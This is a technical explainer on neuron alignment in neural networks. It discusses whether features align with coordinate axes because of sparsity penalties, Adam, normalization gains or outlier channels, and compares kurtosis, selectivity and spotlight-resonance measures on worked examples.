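# Neuron alignment from sparsity penalties, and how to tell it from optimizer, normalization and quantization artifacts

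## What makes a basis privileged, and why is the cause hard to identify?

Neuron alignment is the tendency of a neural network's learned features to line up with single coordinates of its internal vectors, so that one number in a layer tracks one property of the input. People who reverse-engineer networks want this because it would let them study a network one coordinate at a time. Training with a sparsity constraint, a rule that penalizes or prevents many coordinates being active at once, can encourage alignment. But several ordinary parts of training that are unrelated to sparsity also act on coordinates one at a time, including Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, and most normalization layers, which rescale activations between one layer and the next. A network can therefore have special-looking coordinates without any sparsity constraint, and even when a constraint is present,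 it may not be the cause.

### Vectors, features and neurons

At each layer, a network turns its input into a list of $d$ numbers called the activation vector. A language model has one such vector per layer for each token (a word or part of a word). Each position in the list is a coordinate, or channel. The $d$ directions in which only one coordinate is nonzero form the stored basis, the coordinate system in which the computer happens to store the numbers.

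Features are harder to pin down. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, define them as the units of a representation that do not decompose into simpler independent factors. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, consider three working definitions and hold to none of them very firmly. For present purposes the geometry matters more than the definition. A feature corresponds to a direction $W_i$ in activation space, and if several features are present with strengths $f_1, f_2, \ldots$, the activation vector is their weighted sum:

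$$x = f_1 W_1 + f_2 W_2 + \ldots$$

This is why arithmetic on word vectors works, as when "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". The formula doesn't require $W_i$ to point along an axis. If $W_i$ has a single nonzero entry, the feature occupies one coordinate. Otherwise it is spread over several, and someone who inspects one coordinate finds a mixture of features. Bereska and Gavves give the example of a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, and a neuron with a single meaning is called monosemantic.

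A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, contains two kinds of vector, and they need separate treatment. The residual stream is the vector that each layer reads from and adds to; *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes it as the model's main communication channel. Inside each MLP layer (the part of a transformer that processes every token separately) there is a second vector, whose coordinates are the hidden neurons. Leaving out biases and normalization, an MLP layer computes

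$$h = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}\, x), \qquad x \leftarrow x + W_{\text{out}}\, h .$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream, $h$ holds the hidden neurons, and $\sigma$ is an activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The function $\sigma$ acts on each entry of $h$ separately. Apart from normalization, layers read from and write to $x$ only through matrices, so no function like $\sigma$ acts on its entries separately.

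### The rotation argument

A rotation here is multiplication by an orthogonal matrix $Q$, one with $Q^\top Q = I$. It changes coordinates but preserves lengths and angles.

The residual stream of a trained transformer can be rotated by a matrix $Q$ without changing the model's predictions. To rotate everything that enters the stream, we multiply the token embeddings and each $W_{\text{out}}$ on the left by $Q$. We then replace each $W_{\text{in}}$ with $W_{\text{in}} Q^\top$, which undoes the rotation wherever a layer reads the stream. The first layer now receives $Qx$ and computes $W_{\text{in}} Q^\top Q x = W_{\text{in}} x$, as before. So $h$ is unchanged, and the layer adds $Q W_{\text{out}} h$ to the stream, which then holds $Q(x + W_{\text{out}} h)$, the old vector rotated. The same step repeats through all later layers, including attention layers. The matrix that produces the final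 predictions also absorbs a $Q^\top$, so the predictions are identical. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves this and uses the freedom to choose $Q$ to compress models. All layers must share one $Q$ because they add to the same stream, a coupling that *ARO* (2026) emphasizes.

Normalization is the only complication. In its common form, RMSNorm, it divides the vector by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number $\gamma_i$, the per-channel gain:

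$$y_i = \gamma_i \, \frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_j x_j^2}} .$$

The denominator depends only on the length of $x$, which rotation preserves, so the division doesn't break rotation invariance. Multiplying by the gains does break it, because they stretch the vector along the axes. But this multiplication is linear, so one can fold the gains into the next $W_{\text{in}}$ before rotating a finished model. *QuaRot* (2024), which presents a method for running models at low numerical precision, states that the invariance holds only if no rescaling remains inside RMSNorm.

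LayerNorm, the older variant, also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out one direction, the vector of all ones. Ashkboos and colleagues move that subtraction into the neighbouring matrices as well. A small numerical test in *KroQuant* (2026) compared normalizing a random batch of 64-dimensional vectors directly with rotating the batch, normalizing it and rotating it back. The largest discrepancy was $1.7 \times 10^{-6}$ for RMSNorm, which is rounding error, and 0.92 for LayerNorm.

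The argument also holds in a real model. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) rotated the matrices of a 200-million-parameter transformer whose normalization used one shared gain. The rotations changed the test loss of about 3.02 nats by far less than a different random seed would.

The training loss depends only on the function that the network computes, so it is the same for a network and all its rotated copies. It therefore cannot favour one basis for the residual stream over another. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out that, as a result, two networks may match perfectly up to a change of basis without sharing a single residual coordinate. If training picked a basis at random, each feature would spread over all the coordinates, with roughly $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its magnitude on each. In the 2023 model $d$ was 1,280, so any one coordinate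 would hold about 3% of a feature's magnitude.

Real residual streams do not look like that. The 2023 study started from Tim Dettmers's finding that certain coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. That finding is about the size of coordinates. The best evidence about their meaning comes from de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. They took 12 language models, matched every coordinate of one model to its best-correlated coordinate in another, and repeated the matching after randomly rotating one of the two. The average correlation was 0.27 in the stored basis and 0.25 after a full rotation. The gap is small but had the same sign in all 12 pairs. Matching against linguistic properties such as syntax and word meaning gave similar results, and in every setting an optimized rotation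 did much better than the stored basis.

The gap also seems to come mostly from training. In the Pythia models, it averaged 0.003 at random initialization, which was not distinguishable from zero, and 0.014 at the end of training. De Varda and colleagues leave the cause open and name Adam as one possible source.

### Why hidden neurons are different

The rotation argument fails for hidden neurons because of the elementwise function $\sigma$. For example, if two neurons have inputs $(1, -1)$, ReLU gives $(1, 0)$. Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees first gives $(\sqrt{2}, 0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged, so rotating back gives $(1, -1)$ instead of $(1, 0)$. For a general rotation, no adjustment of the surrounding matrices fixes this. Reordering the neurons is still harmless, because an elementwise function does not depend on the order of the entries. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) relies on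 this difference to disguise a model's internals, applying a general rotation to the residual stream but only a permutation to the hidden neurons.

The architecture thus already makes the coordinate directions of $h$ different from all others. *Toy Models of Superposition* calls this a privileged basis, and Bereska and Gavves use the term the same way. The later work on Adam extends the term to the effects of training. That wider sense is the useful one here, so a privileged basis will mean a set of coordinate directions that the architecture or the training process treats differently from other directions.

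Basis alignment is the observed outcome that features or large activations lie along coordinate directions, whatever the cause, whereas calling a basis privileged is a claim about a mechanism. Elhage and colleagues define alignment more strictly in *Toy Models*, where a representation is basis-aligned if every $W_i$ has exactly one nonzero entry, and partially so if every $W_i$ is sparse. They warn that a privileged basis does not guarantee alignment, because a layer may have to represent more features than it has neurons (they call this superposition), in which case the features cannot each have their own neuron.

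The literature does not always distinguish outlier channels from a privileged basis. Caples and Neuhaus, who trained a small language model with and without Adam, write of "outlier channels / privileged basis" as though these were one thing. They measured how unevenly activation sizes are distributed over the coordinates. They left to future work whether learned features sit on the large coordinates, but said they had some early evidence that features do.

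### Why large, and why on an axis?

The 2023 study by Elhage and colleagues separates two questions about a coordinate with extreme values. The first is what the large activation represents or does for the model, and the second is why it lies on a coordinate axis at all.

Explaining why an activation vector is long does not explain why it lies along a coordinate axis. Suppose a model's residual stream must contain a component of length 100, perhaps as a constant offset that later layers use. If that component lies along an axis, one coordinate has a magnitude of 100 and stands out in a plot of the activations. If it is spread evenly over 1,280 coordinates, each has a magnitude of about 2.8 and none stands out. By the rotation argument, both versions can belong to networks that compute the same function. Rotation preserves the vector's length but changes its alignment with the axes, so the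 need for a long vector cannot explain the alignment. A feature can also align with a single coordinate while its activations are of ordinary size.

An outlier channel therefore differs from a feature that occupies one neuron. An outlier channel is a fixed coordinate whose activations are far larger than the others on most tokens. A related phenomenon, the massive activation, is an extreme value in a few coordinates on a few particular tokens, often the first. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports that massive activations stay almost constant through most of the network and act like bias terms that do not depend on the input, but that setting even the largest few to zero makes the model collapse. They are therefore very important to the computation but carry little information about the text. By contrast, a neuron that holds a feature, such as a curve detector in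 a vision model, is quiet on most inputs and active when its property is present.

Outlier channels can still carry some information. The *Primer* mentions earlier work in which the size of outlier coordinates correlated strongly with how often a token occurred in the training data. But token frequency is very different from the kind of content that a sparsity penalty is supposed to align with single neurons.

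### Four mechanisms, one set of axes

Two of the mechanisms that could produce alignment are sparsity constraints. An L1 activation penalty adds the absolute values of the activations to the training loss, with a weight $\lambda$ that sets its strength:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_i |h_i| .$$

A vector of length 1 along an axis adds $\lambda$ to the loss. The same length spread evenly over 1,280 coordinates adds $\sqrt{1280}\,\lambda$, almost 36 times as much. (A penalty on the squares $h_i^2$ would add the same amount in both cases, so it is the absolute value that brings in the axes.)

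A top-k activation imposes sparsity directly. It keeps the $k$ entries of largest magnitude and sets the rest to zero:

$$\text{TopK}(h)_i = \begin{cases} h_i & \text{if } |h_i| \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With $k = 64$, the axis-aligned vector is unchanged, while the evenly spread one keeps 5% of its squared length. Experiments are needed to determine how much such pressures improve the alignment of learned features.

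Adam works on weights and not on activations. For each weight $\theta_i$ it keeps a running average $\hat m_i$ of the gradient and a running average $\hat v_i$ of the squared gradient, and moves the weight by

$$\Delta\theta_i = -\eta \, \frac{\hat m_i}{\sqrt{\hat v_i} + \epsilon},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ a small constant that prevents division by zero. On the first step $\hat m_i$ is the gradient itself and $\sqrt{\hat v_i}$ its absolute value, so each weight with a nonzero gradient moves by about $\eta$, however small that gradient is. If the gradient is $(1, 0.1)$, Adam moves both weights equally, at 45 degrees to the axes. Describe the same problem in rotated coordinates, with the gradient along the first axis, and Adam moves along the gradient. The direction of the step has changed because the description did. Plain gradient descent has no such dependence: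 its path simply rotates when the parameters rotate, a property that Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, call rotation equivariance, and they trace Adam's lack of it to the elementwise division.

A preference among weights can affect the activations because coordinate $i$ of the residual stream gets its contributions from row $i$ of each $W_{\text{out}}$. Rotating the stream mixes these rows, but Adam keeps separate averages for every entry in them. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) notes that Adam computes its gradient statistics in the same basis as the model's parameters.

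The fourth mechanism is the per-channel gain. Although the gains can be folded into the next matrix after training, during training each $\gamma_i$ scales only its own coordinate.

These four rules act at different places but have the same symmetries. Relabeling coordinates or flipping their signs preserves all four, but a general rotation does not. Under relabeling and sign flips, the sum of absolute values stays the same, and magnitude top-k keeps the same entries under their new labels. Sign flips don't change Adam's squared gradients, and relabeling just reorders them. The diagonal matrix of gains also stays diagonal, whereas a rotation generally makes it non-diagonal if the gains are unequal. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, gives the algebra for two of the rules. Squaring a vector's entries and then rotating it is not the same as rotating and then squaring,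 which is why rotation breaks Adam's rule. Among the norms that sum the $p$-th powers of the entries, only $p = 2$ is unchanged by rotation, which rules out L1.

In an ordinary training run, the L1 penalty sums activations, Adam updates weights and the normalization gains multiply channels, all in the same stored basis. Features therefore align with the same coordinate axes whether the cause is L1, Adam, the gains or some combination. Finding features on those axes is evidence that something broke the rotation symmetry, but almost no evidence about which mechanism did. Rotating the activations afterwards does not help identify the cause, because the alignment disappears under rotation whatever its origin.

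The cause is harder to identify in hidden neurons, where sparsity constraints usually act, because the activation function already privileges the same axes without any penalty. A network trained without the penalty may therefore show some alignment, and the relevant comparison is between more and less of it.

An L1 penalty acts on the activations for each input, and Adam acts on weights that all inputs share, so the two might produce different patterns of activity along the same axes. An experimenter can separate the two causes more directly by applying the penalty in one known basis, letting Adam keep its statistics in another, and checking which basis the features align with.

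## Which measurements can tell a sparse code from an outlier channel?

A sparse code and an outlier channel can look the same on a single token, because in both cases a few coordinates account for most of the vector's length. Across tokens, the large coordinates of a sparse code change with the input, while an outlier channel stays at the same coordinate. A statistic computed after averaging over tokens can therefore differ greatly from one computed on each token separately, though both are called kurtosis in the literature.

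### Two kinds of kurtosis

Per-token kurtosis takes the $d$ coordinates of one activation vector and divides their fourth moment by the square of their second moment:

$$K_{\text{token}}(x) = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2\right)^2} .$$

Kurtosis equals 1 if all $d$ coordinates have the same magnitude and $d$ if only one is nonzero. Elhage and colleagues chose it because it needs no threshold, unlike their first measure, which counted residual-stream values above 6. They average the kurtosis over many tokens.

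A random direction gives a value of about 3. The standard way to draw one is to draw $d$ independent Gaussian numbers and rescale the list to length 1, which works because a Gaussian cloud looks the same from every angle. Now suppose each feature has a random direction of this kind. Each contributes Gaussian-looking numbers to the coordinates, and a weighted sum of independent Gaussians is again Gaussian. A Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ has fourth moment $3\sigma^4$, so the ratio is 3. (The exact average over random directions is $3d/(d+2)$, or 2.99 for $d = 1024$.)

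A kurtosis well above 3 therefore means that the features do not point in random directions relative to the axes. But a value of 3 does not prove that their directions are random, because the kurtosis would also be 3 if every feature sat exactly on its own axis and had a Gaussian-distributed strength. Elhage and colleagues mention this case but doubt that it is common, since they expect many features to be absent on most inputs. Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2026), in *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers*, also warn that kurtosis does not determine a distribution, and they use it alongside histograms and a second measure of distance from a Gaussian. They report excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3.

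The other kurtosis comes from He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*. For $n$ tokens, let $x_{\alpha j}$ be the activation of channel $j$ on token $\alpha$. The first step computes the root-mean-square size of each channel over the tokens, and the second takes the moment ratio of those sizes:

$$s_j = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\alpha} x_{\alpha j}^2}, \qquad K_{\text{channel}} = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j s_j^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_j s_j^2\right)^2} .$$

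This channel-RMS kurtosis is 1 when all channels are equally large and approaches $d$ when one channel dominates. The Gaussian reference value of 3 does not apply, because the $s_j$ are sizes already averaged over tokens.

He and colleagues also use a max-median ratio. On each token it divides the largest absolute coordinate by the median absolute coordinate, and they usually average the result over tokens:

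$$\text{MMR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\alpha} \frac{\max_j |x_{\alpha j}|}{\text{median}_j\, |x_{\alpha j}|} .$$

Multiplying all activations by a constant changes none of these measures. He et al. wanted this property because differences in size between channels, rather than their overall scale, hurt low-precision arithmetic.

### The same vectors under each measure

Two artificial sets of activations with $d = 1024$ show how far the measures can disagree.

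In set A, every channel is Gaussian noise of variance 1, and channel 1 also has a constant 32 added. This makes channel 1 an outlier, but the set contains no features. Since $32^2 = 1024$, the constant supplies half of the vector's squared length. In set B, four channels are active on each token, with equal size $a$ and random signs, and the other 1,020 are zero. The four active channels change from token to token, and over many tokens every channel is used equally.

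For A, the second moment is $(1024 + 1024)/1024 = 2$. The fourth powers add up to about 1,057,800, nearly all of it from channel 1, so the fourth moment is about 1,033. The per-token kurtosis is then $1033/2^2 \approx 258$. For B it is

$$\frac{4a^4/1024}{(4a^2/1024)^2} = \frac{1024}{4} = 256 .$$

So per-token kurtosis hardly differs between an outlier channel and a sparse code.

Channel-RMS kurtosis distinguishes A from B. In A, $s_1^2 = 1025$ and every other $s_j^2$ is 1, so the kurtosis is $\frac{1}{1024}(1025^2 + 1023)/2^2 \approx 257$. In B, all the $s_j$ are equal, so it is exactly 1.

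The max-median ratio is about 47 for A, since the median absolute value of unit Gaussian noise is 0.67. It is undefined for B, because more than half of B's coordinates are zero, which makes the median zero. He et al. found their two metrics highly correlated, but they measured residual streams, where exact zeros are rare. The max-median ratio may be unusable after a ReLU or a top-k rule.

A channel-RMS kurtosis of 1 does not show that a code is sparse, because plain Gaussian noise also scores 1. When per-token kurtosis is high and channel-RMS kurtosis is near 1, each token has large coordinates, but they occur in different channels on different tokens.

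Real sparse units rarely take turns evenly, though. If unit $j$ is active with probability $p_j$ and always has the same size when active, then $s_j^2$ is proportional to $p_j$ and

$$K_{\text{channel}} = \frac{\text{mean}(p_j^2)}{\text{mean}(p_j)^2} .$$

If half of the units never fire and the rest fire equally often, the channel-RMS kurtosis is 2, but it can be much higher. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) gave some of their synthetic features frequencies proportional to $i^{-1.1}$, where $i$ is the feature's rank, to imitate Zipf's law. If the 1,024 units of set B fired with those relative frequencies, still four at a time, the channel-RMS kurtosis would be about 49, while per-token kurtosis would stay at 256. A researcher who measured only the channel-RMS kurtosis might well report outlier channels.

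Massive activations cause the opposite confusion. Suppose channel 1 contains only noise on most tokens but reaches 1,024 on one token in 1,024. The channel's mean square is the same as in set A, so the channel-RMS kurtosis is again about 257. But the per-token kurtosis is about 3 on ordinary tokens and over 1,000 on the rare one, so its mean over tokens is about 4. It helps to report the median over tokens as well.

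Computing the same ratio for each channel across tokens helps with both problems. Ji and colleagues define excess kurtosis for a single random variable, after subtracting its mean, and here that variable is one channel's activation. In set A, channel 1 is a Gaussian centred on 32, so its kurtosis across tokens is 3, like that of every other channel. In set B, every channel has a kurtosis of 256, because each is active on 1 token in 256. A constant offset does not raise the kurtosis, however large it is. A rare massive activation does raise it, but only in the channel where it occurs.

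### What a random rotation shows

The usual baseline for per-token kurtosis is to multiply all activations by one random rotation $Q$ and measure again. Elhage and colleagues did this with their model's residual stream and got values almost exactly 3.

Per-token kurtosis drops to about 3 in both example sets. In A, the constant becomes 32 times the first column of $Q$. The entries of that column are about $1/32$ in size, so every channel receives an offset of order 1 and no channel stands out. In B, each new coordinate is a sum of four random entries of $Q$, which also looks Gaussian. The drop shows that the original coordinates were special, but not why.

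The rotation reduces A's channel-RMS kurtosis from 257 to about 1.5 (the offsets still make some channels slightly larger than others). B's stays at 1, so a researcher who applied the baseline only to this measure would conclude that B's basis is arbitrary, even though its code is perfectly axis-aligned.

The rotation has to be dense, which means that every new coordinate mixes many old ones. Ji and colleagues prove a version of this for kurtosis across tokens. If the channels are independent and have equal variance, a dense orthogonal matrix shrinks their excess kurtosis by a factor of order $1/d$. Each new channel's excess is the old excess times the sum of the fourth powers of one row of the matrix, and for a random rotation that sum is about $3/d$. If each unit fired independently on 1 token in 256, the excess would fall from 253 to about 0.7. A signed permutation, which only reorders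 coordinates and flips signs, is also orthogonal, but each of its rows has a single nonzero entry, so it leaves the kurtosis unchanged. This makes it a good check on the code, and Singh runs signed permutations and dense rotations as separate controls when testing Adam.

The kurtosis baseline is less informative for hidden neurons because the activation function already raises kurtosis. If a layer has random weights and its inputs to ReLU are Gaussian, ReLU halves both the second and fourth moments, which gives a kurtosis of $1.5/0.5^2 = 6$ before any training. A top-k rule sets a higher minimum. A vector of $d$ entries with at most $k$ nonzero always has a per-token kurtosis of at least $d/k$, so keeping 64 of 1,024 entries guarantees at least 16. A high value in such a layer confirms that the top-k rule is active, but it doesn't show that any feature has its own neuron.

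### What rotation moves and what it leaves alone

He and colleagues derive an identity that explains how a rotation can lower the channel-RMS kurtosis without removing any structure from the data. Put the tokens in the rows of a matrix $X$ with $d$ columns, and scale it so that the average squared activation is 1. The feature Gram matrix, written here with a factor $1/n$, is

$$G = \frac{1}{n} X^\top X .$$

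Its entry $G_{ij}$ is the average product of channels $i$ and $j$, so the diagonal entry $G_{jj}$ is $s_j^2$. Because the $s_j^2$ average to 1, the squared diagonal entries add up to $d\,K_{\text{channel}}$.

The sum of all squared entries of $G$ is the trace of $G^2$. A trace does not change when one moves the first factor of a product to the end, so

$$\sum_{i,j} G_{ij}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\,\text{Tr}(X^\top X X^\top X) = \frac{1}{n^2}\,\text{Tr}(X X^\top X X^\top) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{\alpha,\beta} (x_\alpha \cdot x_\beta)^2 .$$

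Splitting the left side into diagonal and off-diagonal entries gives

$$d\,K_{\text{channel}} + \sum_{i \neq j} G_{ij}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{\alpha,\beta} (x_\alpha \cdot x_\beta)^2 .$$

The right side depends only on the inner products between tokens, which a rotation preserves, so the total on the left is fixed. A rotation can only move parts of that total between the diagonal and the rest of the matrix. In set A, with everything divided by $d$, the total is about 257, all of it on the diagonal when the number of tokens is large. After a random rotation, 1.5 remains on the diagonal and about 255 has become correlation between channels. The large constant vector is still in the data, but it now appears as a thousand channels whose offsets always occur together.

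The total also sets a ceiling on the channel-RMS kurtosis. If all tokens have nearly the same vector, the inner products are as large as they can be and the ceiling is $d$. The kurtosis reaches its ceiling when the off-diagonal entries are all zero, meaning that the axes coincide with the principal components of the data (computed without subtracting the mean). Whether a network comes near its ceiling therefore depends on the basis. He and colleagues found that with some optimizers other than Adam, the tokens were more alike but most of the total came from off-diagonal entries. The baseline rotation should be random, because a rotation fitted to the data could produce a high channel-RMS kurtosis from any activations with uneven variance, whatever basis training had used.

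$G$ cannot be used to tell whether a code is sparse, because it contains only averages of pairwise products. In set B, $G$ is the identity matrix, as it would be for Gaussian noise, and rotation does not change it.

### Measures that look for features

Kurtosis describes how activations are distributed but not what they represent. A layer could be very sparse and still have neurons that each respond to dozens of unrelated features. Its sparsity would then do little to help someone interpret the network neuron by neuron.

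Jermyn and colleagues measure selectivity directly. They work with small networks on synthetic data and so know what the features are. Let $u_{ij}$ be the response of neuron $i$ to an input in which only feature $j$ is present, at strength 1. The selectivity score is

$$r_i = \frac{\max_j u_{ij}}{\sum_j \max(u_{ij}, 0) + \delta}, \qquad \delta = 10^{-10},$$

the strongest response divided by the sum of all positive responses. The small $\delta$ prevents division by zero for a neuron that never fires. A neuron that responds to one feature scores 1, and one that responds equally to $m$ features scores $1/m$. With the 512 features in their experiments, a neuron that always outputs 32 would score 1/512. An outlier channel of the kind in set A thus gets a very low score, however large it is.

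They count a neuron as monosemantic if $r_i > 0.999$, though they call the exact threshold arbitrary. This is strict because the responses to the other 511 features together must stay below about a thousandth of the main response, which is easy for a ReLU that outputs exact zeros and harder for a smoother function. The score comes from inputs with a single feature, whereas a typical training sample had eight, so it doesn't show whether a neuron stays selective when features interfere.

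The larger limitation is that computing $r_i$ requires a list of the features, which nobody has for a language model. Researchers can substitute human labels or features found by another method, but then $r_i$ also depends on how good those are.

Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, offers a measure that needs a candidate basis and no feature list. Its input is a set of unit vectors $\hat b_1, \ldots, \hat b_m$ that may be privileged. The method takes two of them, starts a pointer at $\hat b_\alpha$ and turns it through a full circle in the plane that contains $\hat b_\beta$. At each angle $\theta$ it records the fraction of activation vectors that lie within a cone around the pointer:

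$$f(\theta) = \frac{\left|\{x \in D : \hat{x} \cdot R_{\alpha\beta}(\theta)\, \hat b_\alpha \geq \epsilon\}\right|}{|D|} .$$

Here $D$ is the set of activation vectors, $\hat x$ is $x$ scaled to length 1, $R_{\alpha\beta}(\theta)$ is the rotation in that plane, and $\epsilon$ is the cosine of the cone's half-angle. The procedure then moves on to the next pair. If activations cluster around the basis vectors, $f$ rises and falls as the pointer passes them. Peaks halfway between basis vectors mean that activations cluster away from the axes, and a flat curve means that they have no preferred direction. For comparison, Bird runs the same calculation on the basis vectors themselves. A signed variant subtracts the vectors in the opposite cone, so it can distinguish neurons that respond positively to some image classes and negatively to others.

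Bird tested the method on small autoencoders, networks trained to reproduce their input. Their activation function was a form of tanh that acts along a chosen set of directions instead of the stored axes. In a network with ten latent neurons, Bird compared a random basis, the stored basis and the activation function's own basis on the same activations. Only the activation function's basis gave a clear oscillation. The method is useful here mainly because it can show which of several known bases the activations follow. If the relevant basis is not among the candidates, it may show nothing. When several mechanisms share a basis, a peak is not enough to identify the cause. Bird lists initialization, normalization, regularization, optimizers and the output format as possible sources besides the activation function.

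The method also depends heavily on $\epsilon$. Most of Bird's plots use 0.9 or 0.8, but for one network a signal appeared only once $\epsilon$ was lowered to 0.6, where the untrained network also gave a nonzero reading. In the worked example, a vector from set A lies about 45 degrees from axis 1, and a vector from set B lies 60 degrees from each of its four active axes. Both fall outside the 26-degree cone that $\epsilon = 0.9$ allows. At $\epsilon = 0.6$, every token of A counts when the pointer is on axis 1, but no token of B counts near any axis. B registers only below 0.5, with about 0.2% of tokens per direction. In a wide layer, an outlier channel can therefore produce a far stronger signal of "alignment" than a real sparse code. Bird's latent layers were small, with 10 or 24 neurons in the plotted examples. A layer with $d = 1024$ would also have 523,776 planes to check.

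Clustering of the whole dataset around the axes suggests that single neurons represent single concepts but does not establish it, so Bird repeats the signed test on labelled subsets such as ships and frogs.

All of these measures assume directions that stay fixed from token to token. In a LessWrong post, Guda describes residual-stream structure relative to the direction of whichever token the model is about to predict, and contrasts it with a fixed privileged basis. Such structure could exist without any basis alignment.

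### Removing the outliers before measuring

Since an outlier channel can look like a sparse code in per-token kurtosis, a simple precaution is to remove it and measure again, either by subtracting each channel's mean over tokens or by deleting the few channels with the largest $s_j$. In set A, either method leaves only noise, so the per-token kurtosis falls from 258 to 3 and the channel-RMS kurtosis from 257 to 1. In set B, the means are already zero, and deleting one channel of 1,024 changes almost nothing.

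Deleting a channel removes outliers whose sign varies from token to token and massive activations on rare tokens, while subtracting the channel's mean removes neither. For selectivity scores, though, subtraction can be the better choice, because deletion can discard a selective neuron. For example, a neuron that outputs 33 on one feature and 32 on everything else scores about 1/512 before the constant 32 is subtracted and 1 afterward.

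For their centring check, He and colleagues instead subtracted the average over each token's coordinates and found no qualitative change in channel-RMS kurtosis. In set A, this would subtract about 0.03 from every coordinate and leave the outlier in place.

Deletion also helps identify unevenly used sparse units. In the Zipf-like version of set B, deleting the busiest channel lowers the channel-RMS kurtosis from 49 to about 24, and deleting the ten busiest lowers it to about 6. A gradual decline like this points to uneven use rather than outliers, which would make the kurtosis collapse after one or two deletions. When the decline falls between these patterns, the evidence is weaker, and checking how often the top channels are active can help distinguish the two.

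The table gives the results for both example sets. Removing channel means or the top channel barely changes any entry for B, so the table shows the effect of removal only for A.

| Measure | A: outlier channel | B: even sparse code | A and B after a random rotation | A after removal | What it can distinguish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token kurtosis | 258 | 256 | 3 and 3 | 3 | Special axes from random ones, but not an outlier channel from a sparse code |
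| Max-median ratio | 47 | undefined | 5 and 5 | 5 | Tokens with an extreme coordinate from tokens without one; fails when most entries are zero |
| Channel-RMS kurtosis | 257 | 1 | 1.5 and 1 | 1 | Unequal channels from equal ones, but not outlier channels from massive activations or unevenly used sparse units |
| Kurtosis of one channel across tokens | 3 | 256 | 3 and 3 | 3 | A constant offset from occasional activity, but not a feature from a rare spike |
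| Off-diagonal Gram mass, divided by $d$ | 0 | 0 | 255 and 0 | 0 | Correlated channels from uncorrelated ones; insensitive to sparsity |
| Selectivity score $r_i$ | 1/512 for the constant channel, with 512 features | 1 if each unit has its own feature | low, because each coordinate mixes many features | depends on whether the channel also carries a feature | Selective neurons from unselective ones, if the features are known |
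| Spotlight resonance | strong peak on axis 1 at $\epsilon = 0.6$ | faint peaks, only below $\epsilon = 0.5$ | no peaks on the stored axes | no peak | Which candidate basis the activations follow, but not which mechanism privileged it |

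## Does Adam create a preferred basis without any sparsity penalty?

Adam can produce outlier channels in a transformer's residual stream even without a sparsity penalty. Language models trained with Adam develop them, while similar models trained with gradient descent mostly do not. But Adam isn't the only cause, because outliers can persist when Adam's statistics are computed in a random basis. Most of this evidence is about the size of activations, so it is weak evidence that features occupy single neurons.

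### One step in two coordinate systems

Adam's dependence on the basis comes from the squared gradients it keeps for each weight. Suppose a model has two weights, with gradient $g = (4, 3)$, and the rotation is

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.6 \\ -0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Rotating the gradient gives $Qg = (5, 0)$, and squaring its entries gives $(25, 0)$. In the opposite order, squaring gives $(16, 9)$ and rotating that gives $(18.2, -2.4)$, which cannot be a list of squares because one entry is negative. Expanding the first entry of the rotated gradient shows where the difference comes from:

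$$(0.8\,g_1 + 0.6\,g_2)^2 = 0.64\,g_1^2 + 0.96\,g_1 g_2 + 0.36\,g_2^2 .$$

Adam keeps averages of $g_1^2$ and $g_2^2$ but not of $g_1 g_2$, so its statistics in one basis don't determine its statistics in another.

The table compares the first step in both coordinate systems, with a learning rate of 0.1.

| Optimizer | Step in the original coordinates | Step in the rotated coordinates | Rotated step, turned back |
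|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (−0.4, −0.3) | (−0.5, 0) | (−0.4, −0.3) |
| Adam | (−0.1, −0.1) | (−0.1, 0) | (−0.08, −0.06) |

Gradient descent makes the same move either way. Adam's two moves differ by about 8 degrees in direction and by 40% in length.

In the original coordinates, Adam's step runs along the diagonal, as far as possible from both axes. So an optimizer can depend on the axes without pulling anything toward them. We can't tell from the algebra whether Adam aligns activations with coordinates, so that has to be tested empirically.

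### Which update rules depend on the basis

Singh gives a general test for optimizers. Let $G$ be the gradient of a weight matrix, arranged so that its columns correspond to the coordinates we want to rotate. A rotation then turns $G$ into $GQ$. A memoryless rule $\Phi$, one that uses only the current gradient, is equivariant if $\Phi(GQ) = \Phi(G)Q$ for every orthogonal $Q$. Singh shows, following an earlier result on equivariant functions, that this holds exactly when

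$$\Phi(G) = H(GG^\top)\,G$$

for some matrix-valued function $H$.

The matrix $GG^\top$ contains the inner products between the rows of $G$. Rotating $G$ leaves it unchanged, since $(GQ)(GQ)^\top = GQQ^\top G^\top = GG^\top$, so any rule of this form passes the test. The converse holds because two gradients with the same $GG^\top$ are rotations of each other, and an equivariant rule must give them updates that differ by the same rotation. An equivariant rule can therefore mix or rescale the rows of $G$, but it cannot single out a column.

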